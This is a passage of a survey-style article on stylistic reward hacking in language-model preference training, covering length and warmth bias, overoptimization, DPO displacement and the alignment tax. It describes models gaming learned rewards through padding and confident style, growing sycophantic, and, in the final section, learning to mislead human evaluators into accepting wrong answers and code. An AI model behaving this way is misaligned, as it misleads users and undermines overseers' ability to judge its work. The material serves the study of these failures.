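# Stylistic reward hacking and its cost to accuracy in coding, mathematics and factual tasks

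## What stylistic reward hacking is and what counts as damage

Developers turn a language model, a program trained to continue text, into a chatbot partly by training it on people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements depend on whether an answer is right, but also on its length, its layout, and how confident and friendly it sounds. Stylistic reward hacking happens when training raises a model's measured reward through these style features without making its answers better in the way the developers wanted. The model may become worse at coding, mathematics or factual questions, or its answers may only become more tiresome to read.

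A vote on LMArena shows how the process can start. LMArena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. One chatbot wrote that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly pointed out the difference in volume. The visitor voted for the first. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who moved a recipe from the large pan to the small one would have almost twice the right amount of batter. Surge AI, which published the example, thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. That explanation rests on a single vote, and Surge AI has an interest in the matter because it sells human-labelled data and its post attacks LMArena.

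If a developer adds the vote to a training set, the record will contain the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

### From a preference to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

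Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of raters' eye movements, includes an item about flavourings for beef patties where the answer marked as more helpful includes the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon".

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

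$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks the first answer. A one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the reward model initially scores the correct cake-pan answer two points above the wrong one, the loss on that record is 2.13, but with the scores reversed it is 0.13. So training pushes the reward model to score the wrong answer higher, and over thousands of records it rewards whatever the chosen answers tend to have in common.

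The answers that human raters prefer share some stylistic features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 records from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information would fit that figure by giving lists a bonus of about 0.64 points. The raters may have had good reasons, since the answers with lists might also have been better, but we can't tell from these data whether they were. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preferences equally well, and that collecting more of the same data does not remove the ambiguity.

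Reward models can make large errors on individual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics question in the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it scored, although the answer was wrong and ignored the required format.

RLHF then trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers, to maximize

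$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, penalizes moving answer probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. A small $\beta$ makes this penalty weak. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimization of the reward model. It limits how far the policy can move, but it penalizes a shift towards padded answers as much as an equally large shift towards correct ones.

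Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use it, is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. If the chosen answers in the data are mostly the longer ones, DPO can train the model to write longer answers even without a reward model.

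GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a different sort of change. It needs a reward, which can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer, and it alters how the reward feeds into learning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers. Each answer's score $r_i$ then becomes its standing within the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

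and training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less so. The division has a side effect that matters for style. Suppose eight answers to a problem are all correct and a reward model scores them between 2.0 and 2.2, with the longer ones slightly ahead. Dividing by the small standard deviation stretches that gap to full size, and length alone decides what the policy learns from the prompt.

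### Reward hacking and imitation

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) follow Skalse and colleagues in defining reward hacking as optimizing the proxy used in training, $\tilde{r}$, in a way that lowers expected performance under $r^\star$, which represents what developers actually want. Many people use the term more loosely, for any rise in the proxy that brings no rise in quality. The looser sense is more convenient for asking about accuracy because it does not assume a loss. Even under the formal definition, reward hacking does not guarantee wrong answers, since $r^\star$ includes things like concision. A model that pads every reply does worse under $r^\star$ even if every fact is still right. Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking.

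Both senses require a reward. A model can also pick up a style from SFT, but there it copies example answers and nothing scores its own attempts, so there is no reward to hack. The best-known study of friendly chatbots, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), used SFT to train five models on replies rewritten in a warmer tone. An experiment of this kind can show what damage a warm style does once a model has it. Finding out whether, and how far, preference training would push a model into that style needs an experiment with a reward. Released chatbots have usually gone through both kinds of training, so a wordy or gushing style in one of them is weak evidence about which stage produced it.

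### Style and substance

A style feature is a property of how an answer is written, while substance is what the answer says, including its claims, calculations and any code. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users, sorts style into verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Layout, such as headings and bullet points, can also be counted as style.

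Stylistic reward hacking is easy to recognize in simple cases. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a model that used to score 68%. After an update, its expected accuracy is about 70%, with run-to-run variation of about 2 percentage points. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." He and colleagues rewrote this answer in six ways that they regard as potential reward hacks. One rewrite repeats the sentence in longer words and another changes "can" to "should", which sounds firmer, but neither tells the user anything new.

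A third rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay near the estimate, a number that appears nowhere in the question. This is a new and possibly false claim, though it may sound like a careful tone.

The plain answer is also flawed because it leaves out the variation between runs. A longer reply could explain that a single run might well land anywhere from 68% to 72%, so one result of 68% would not show that the update had failed. This reply is both longer and better, so a rater's preference for it doesn't reveal which quality led to the choice. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which analyzes votes on the website now known as LMArena, gives a similar example from reasoning questions, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

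Raters' explanations are of limited help in telling whether they preferred an answer for its correctness or its length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgements, about half of the written reasons contained a keyword that its compilers tied to correctness, and about a third contained one tied to length or detail. But the correctness keywords included "complete" and "informative", which a rater might just as well use to praise a long answer.

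In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the perceived quality of an answer as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, while "information mass" is the amount of information and does depend on length. With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer pasted three times over, which made it longer without adding information, lost to the original more often than it won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. GPT-4's preferences therefore did not depend on length alone. However, the measure of information counts new content whether or not the user needed it, and a judge that favours more content in general will favour some padding.

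Lamparth and colleagues offer a sharper definition. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are held fixed, and relevant otherwise. The definition is relative to a set of prompts and answers, which seems right because length could be spurious for questions about capital cities and relevant for proofs. It also classifies whole features, so length counts as relevant if some of the extra words are useful, even if most are not.

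### What a falling score can mean

The usual measure of damage is the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase for drops that they saw after RLHF on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, among others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction, which works for style training as well as for the safety training they study:

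$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{before}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{after}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_{\mathrm{eval}}$ for a fixed suite of tests and $\Phi$ for the score. A model whose score falls from 80% to 74% has a tax of 6 percentage points, and a negative tax is an improvement. The tax depends on which model counts as "before" (the raw pretrained model and the SFT model can give different values) and on the mix of tests, since a gain in coding can cancel a loss in factual recall.

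The formula also doesn't identify causes. Sun and colleagues focus on training updates that overwrite older abilities, but they list other possible contributors, including poorly specified objectives, changes in how readily the model refuses, and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. For style training, it helps to separate four ways a correct mark can become incorrect. Suppose that before training, a model correctly answered how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 6.

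- Lost knowledge or skill. The model now gets 62, however the user words the question. A model that has merely stopped writing out its working is a milder case, because a prompt that requests the steps should bring the 72 back.
- A changed willingness to contradict the user. The model still gives 72 to the plain question, but agrees with a user who adds "I think it's 66". Ibrahim and colleagues separate this from ordinary error by putting each question to the model with and without a wrong belief attached, so that mistakes common to both versions cancel out.
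- A broken output format. The model can do the sum but does not deliver the result in the form the task requires, perhaps because three friendly paragraphs use up the length limit before the number arrives. In coding, one chatty sentence in the middle of a program can stop it from running.
- A scoring error. The model answers 72 in an acceptable form and the grader marks it wrong. Automatic graders often use a text pattern to pick out the final number, and a cheerful closing line about "all 12 boxes" can leave the grader with 12. A language model acting as judge can err in the other direction and pass a wrong answer because it reads well, which would hide a real loss.

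Unlike a scoring error, the other three can harm users. They need different remedies, and only lost knowledge or skill means the model has become less capable.

Six tests come up repeatedly in this research, and they are not equally exposed to these problems.

| Test | Content | Usual marking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects | Match the letter |
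| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Match the final number |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python programming tasks | Run the code against unit tests |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions with short answers | Match a list of accepted answers, or use a judge |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | Human or model judge, or multiple choice |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | Match the letter |

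MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and answering with a letter leaves almost no room for style, so a steady MMLU score is poor evidence that a model's free-text answers have stayed accurate. The standard versions of these six tests also rarely include a user who states a mistaken opinion, so a model could become much more likely to agree with its users without any of the six scores changing.

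## Why rewarding style could lower accuracy in other tasks

The RLHF objective, which balances average reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, has an exact solution. In the form that Lamparth and colleagues use, it is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it still shows how a bonus for style can lower accuracy.

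Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, a terse correct one with probability 0.7 and a warm wrong one with probability 0.3, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. If the reward counts only correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the correct answer gets a weight of $0.7 \times e^{2} \approx 5.17$ and the wrong one stays at 0.3, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 94.5%. If the reward model also adds 1.5 points for warmth, the wrong answer's weight becomes $0.3 \times e^{3} \approx 6.03$, and accuracy falls to about 46%. This reward model still scores a correct answer above an equally warm wrong one, but it gives more points for warmth than for correctness.

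Only the gap between the two scores matters here, so any warmth bonus above 1 point takes accuracy below the original 70%. The size of the drop depends on $\beta$. The same rewards give 64.5% accuracy when $\beta$ is 2 and 1.5% when it is 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. The KL penalty doesn't help much in this example, because the harmful move from 70% to 46% has a KL divergence of 0.12, which is less than the 0.19 for the move from 70% to 94.5%.

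The example is extreme because the model has no answer that is both warm and correct. If 0.1 of the original 0.7 belonged to a warm correct answer, which would earn 2.5 points, accuracy would end up at about 76%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the model's warm answers are already wrong more often than its other answers.

All of this concerns the prompts used in training. The solution treats each prompt separately, so a bonus for warmth on requests for advice creates no incentive to change the model's answer to an algebra problem. For accuracy to fall on other tasks, training on some prompts must also affect the model's answers to others. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in how well they account for this effect.

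### Overoptimization of the reward

Optimizing a language model hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the quality that developers wanted to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

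If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, with $a$ controlling the early gains and $b$ the later losses. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they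 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their analysis of noise can also be applied to style. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra proxy point then raises the gold score, on average, by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it doesn't fall. In this model, rewarding warmth that is unrelated to correctness would waste some of the training without making answers worse. For answers to get worse, there must be another factor, such as a style feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

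More preference data raises the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. A developer who allows more divergence than $\log M$ supports risks overoptimization.

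DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

None of these experiments measured accuracy. The gold score also comes from a preference model, which could reward style as the proxy does. Overoptimization best explains damage on the kinds of prompts used in training. If those include mathematics and coding, and a preference-trained reward model grades the answers, training can directly reward style at the expense of correctness on those tasks. Overoptimization alone does not explain why a model trained only on casual conversation would get worse at algebra.

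### Features that occur together in human text

Warm human writing often consoles or encourages someone and seldom contradicts them. A language model that learned from such text might represent warmth and agreement in overlapping ways, so that training it to be warmer would also make it more likely to agree.

As a model processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often treat a feature like warmth as a direction in the space of these activations. They can then measure the overlap between two features as the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine between warmth and agreement is 0.5, moving the activations one unit towards warmth also moves them half a unit towards agreement.

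Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured something close to this in four open models. They computed a warmth direction by subtracting the average activations on 100 neutral exchanges from those on 100 emotionally supportive ones. They computed a compliance direction by contrasting harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B had answered with ones it had refused. They repeated the measurement after two kinds of SFT. Ordinary warmth training used replies rewritten in a warmer tone. The low-agreeableness version paired blunt, sceptical user messages with warm, calming replies, to break the link between warmth and going along with the user. The table gives the average absolute cosine between the two directions across the middle layers.

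| Model | Before training | Ordinary warmth training | Low-agreeableness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Only Llama started with a strong overlap, an angle of about 32 degrees. The other three models were at 86 to 88 degrees, close to perpendicular. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size Llama uses, have an average cosine of about 0.012, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Cheung and Yang give two reasons to discount the Llama figure. The compliance direction came from Llama's own behaviour, and Llama had very little safety training to begin with.

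Ordinary warmth training lowered the cosine in all four models, which counts against the idea that such training strengthens the link. Compared with ordinary warmth training, the low-agreeableness version gave a lower cosine in three models, but only by 0.001 to 0.004, and a higher one in Qwen. The cosine also didn't predict behaviour. After ordinary warmth training, Llama's compliance with harmful requests fell from 96% to 56%, while SmolLM3's rose from 38% to 52%, even though its directions were nearly perpendicular.

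These measurements give the co-occurrence account little support, but they are also a loose test of it. Complying with a harmful request is different from accepting a false belief, and a cosine without its sign can't show whether warmth goes with compliance or with refusal. The behavioural results support the account somewhat more. All four models complied with fewer harmful requests after low-agreeableness training than after ordinary warmth training, so what appears alongside warmth in the data does seem to matter. But in three of the four, blunt user messages with the original replies reduced compliance even more, so the bluntness may account for much of the reduction.

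### Shared parameters and forgetting

A model uses the same parameters for conversation, arithmetic and code, so an update that makes its replies friendlier can also make its calculations less accurate. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe the alignment tax of safety training as this kind of loss, in which the model forgets general abilities. Style training, or any other further training, could have the same effect.

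Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives the idea a geometric form. Let $v$ be the direction in activation space that training pushes along. In Young's paper this is safety, but the algebra is the same for warmth. Let $c$ be the direction in which some capability, say arithmetic, improves fastest. Both have length 1. Training shifts the model's activations by $\delta$, whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$ that comes from the KL penalty. For small shifts, the trained trait changes by $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$ and the capability by $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest possible gain in the trait for a given change in capability is

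$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

Young defines the tax rate for one capability as $\tau = (v \cdot c)^2$, the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and $c$. With several capabilities, $\tau$ is the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the space spanned by their directions. Training can still raise the trait by $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ without changing any of these capabilities.

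Suppose the cosine between warmth and arithmetic is −0.2. Shifting the model straight towards warmth then lowers arithmetic by $0.2B$. But $\tau$ is only 0.04, and a shift that leaves arithmetic unchanged still achieves 98% of the warmth gain. In this model, developers can avoid most of the loss while giving up little warmth, unless the overlap is large.

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so +0.2 gives the same tax rate as −0.2, even though the push towards warmth would improve arithmetic when the cosine is positive. Young describes a rate near 1 as the case where any gain in safety reduces capability, but the formula gives that result only when the two directions oppose each other. The rate is better read as a measure of how strongly the trait and the capability are linked, whether the link is helpful or harmful.

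Young also splits the tax into two parts. The first comes from real overlap between skills. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for instance, both require a sense of what the reader believes. The second part arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to share space. For $m'$ unrelated capabilities in $d$ dimensions, this second part is about $m'/d$, or 1% for 40 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow. Measuring the loss on each task in different-sized models from the same family could therefore separate the two parts, but Young reports no such measurements. The theory also assumes that features are directions and that training moves the model only a little, and Young concedes that many other theories would fit the same earlier findings.

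### What DPO does with the rejected answer

DPO could also lower accuracy because its loss depends on the relative probability of the chosen and rejected answers, not on how likely either one is. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.20, and training lowers the chosen answer to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss improves because the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, even though the chosen answer's probability has halved. The lost 0.29 of probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

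In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the answers a model is trained to prefer falls even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the preferred answer. To see where it goes, they trained small models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single tokens. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

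Razin and colleagues explain that the update pushes along the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words. For near-synonyms, most of the shared meaning cancels out, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word. The same problem can occur with longer answers. When they used direct preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

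Style preferences might be especially prone to displacement, since two responses that differ only in tone have much the same content, but this is a guess. In these experiments, a particular similarity measure computed from the model's internal representations predicted displacement, while measures based on shared wording did not identify the pairs that caused it. The damage may also be quite localized. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply.

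Training against a rejected answer can also shift probability toward the answers the model already considers most likely, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the problem to rejected answers that are already very unlikely. Lowering their probability further teaches the model little about the preference but still shifts probability among the other answers. When a training step lowers the score of a rejected token, it raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 90%, the runner-up just under 10% and the rejected token 0.01%. One step of size 1 on the scores takes the leader to about 95% and the runner-up to about 5%. This helps if the leader was correct, but it makes the model less accurate if the runner-up was correct, even though the comparison did not involve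 the runner-up.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that these tasks are vulnerable because so few responses are correct. If training shifts probability to unintended responses, many of them may still be acceptable in conversation, but a sum has only one right result. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that lowering the probability of rejected answers contributes to DPO's advantage over SFT on data unlike the training set.

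An experiment in Yuan's *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) shows that the damage can be uneven. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO on 549 pairs of answers about company filings. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was long and analytical, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates, so these pairs differed in both style and content. An added SFT term held the chosen answers' probability roughly steady, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones.

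Averaged over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points at extracting details from a filing and by 3.5 points at writing tool calls. On a routing task, where the right answer is one of five fixed labels, it fell by 30 points, from 93.8% to 63.6%. Invalid labels explain only part of this drop. They made up 11% of routing answers at the end of training, and another 26% of answers were valid labels but wrong. Keeping the chosen answers' probability steady was evidently not enough to prevent damage. The cause is otherwise unclear because Yuan did not test training without the SFT term or with style-neutral pairs, and ordinary forgetting could produce a similar pattern.

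### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results for which tasks lose accuracy and for two experiments. The first experiment compares the model with a style-neutral control, a second model trained the same way on comparable data without the style. The second tests whether a suitable prompt restores the lost accuracy.

| Explanation | Tasks most at risk | Loss in a style-neutral control | Recovery through prompting |
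|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Tasks like the training prompts, where the reward model judges style more easily than correctness; worse with longer training | Smaller, if its reward ignores style | Likely while the correct answer keeps a fair probability |
| Co-occurring features | Questions where the right answer contradicts or disappoints the user | Little or none | Likely, for example by asking for blunt corrections |
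| Forgetting | Skills that the new training data does not exercise, whatever the user believes | About equal, for updates of similar size | Poor |
| DPO displacement | Tasks with few acceptable outputs, such as sums, code and fixed labels | About equal, if it also uses DPO on equally similar pairs | Uncertain, since it depends on where the probability went |

Young's geometry makes the forgetting row harder to interpret. If accuracy loss depends on the direction of the change in the model as well as its size, a neutral control could change just as much and lose less accuracy. A larger loss in the warm model would then be compatible with both forgetting and co-occurring features, and telling them apart would require comparing the losses across tasks.

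*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version of the prompting check. If the base model can do a task and the fine-tuned model fails completely, the guide diagnoses forgetting. If careful prompting or a few worked examples restore the skill, it concludes that training has suppressed the skill without erasing it. This is a reasonable first test but not a decisive one, because worked examples can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it has already learned, and one failed prompt doesn't prove that the skill is gone.

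Prompts can also lower accuracy without any training. In *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of how well models adapt their reasoning to individual users, average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 61.8% when the models received the user's preferences along with the question. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but rose by 5.4% on a test of everyday common sense. *PrefDisco* attributes the losses to reinforcement learning on mathematics, which leaves models with only a few reliable ways to reason, and to preferences that prevent them from using those ways. Forgetting cannot be the cause, because the models' parameters never changed. A model that has learned a style through training might lose accuracy in a similar way on every question, even when nobody has asked for the style.

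## Experiments on length and persuasive writing

Answers usually get longer during RLHF. Early researchers noticed this but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the rise in reward comes from length alone. They trained Llama-7B on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and synthetic dialogues for which a model wrote one helpful and one deliberately unhelpful reply (RLCD). They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

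To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Suppose a 110-token answer scores no better after training, but the model now writes 230 tokens instead of 110, and 230-token answers always scored higher. The whole gain is then due to length. The table gives the share of the gain that remained within bins and the rate at which each trained model beat the SFT model it started from.

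| Preferences | Average length, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few bins contained both. The share was still only 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers to about 120 tokens. The Stack model was already writing close to the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by adding words.

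The last column comes from an experiment that dropped the reward model altogether. For an answer of length $\mathrm{len}(y)$ the reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length earns 1 point and one of 78 tokens earns half a point, whatever they say. This reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets.

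The judges responded to more than length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length also changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, leading the model to reach the target through more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack.

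In the WebGPT preference data, humans chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one (55.7% of the time). Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. It barely improved on most pairs, and the longer answer had won in most of the pairs on which it became confident. Most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

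Singhal and colleagues did not check the answers against known solutions, so the results don't show whether the answers became less accurate. The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may themselves favour longer answers.

DPO has the same problem, and it is more puzzling because a small difference in length between preferred and rejected answers can lead to much longer outputs. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 for the summaries. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a weaker pull towards the starting model (a smaller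 $\beta$) made them longer still.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio that replaces a reward model's score in its loss. This quantity had little or no relation to length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained model wrote. Standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs, which includes no comparisons of the model's new, longer answers, so the data can't show that the extra length has stopped being useful.

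Learning to write longer answers may also keep a model from learning other things. In an ordinary DPO run on the dialogues, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training made answers longer without raising it. A run with a length penalty improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour longer ones, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of the shorter answers. But this result, too, measures preference rather than accuracy. The closest this line of work comes to an accuracy result is in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), where a DPO variant that shortened answers by 10–40% improved performance, especially in reasoning.

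### Convincing answers that are still wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. In the first task, a version of Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right option and one tempting wrong one, and the model picked an option and argued for it. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 on average.

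Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the question-answering task. They trained the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and the "task-specific" one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so as a substitute they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with individual evaluators' judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

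Human evaluators judged model outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and access to the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code. They earned bonuses for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
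|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
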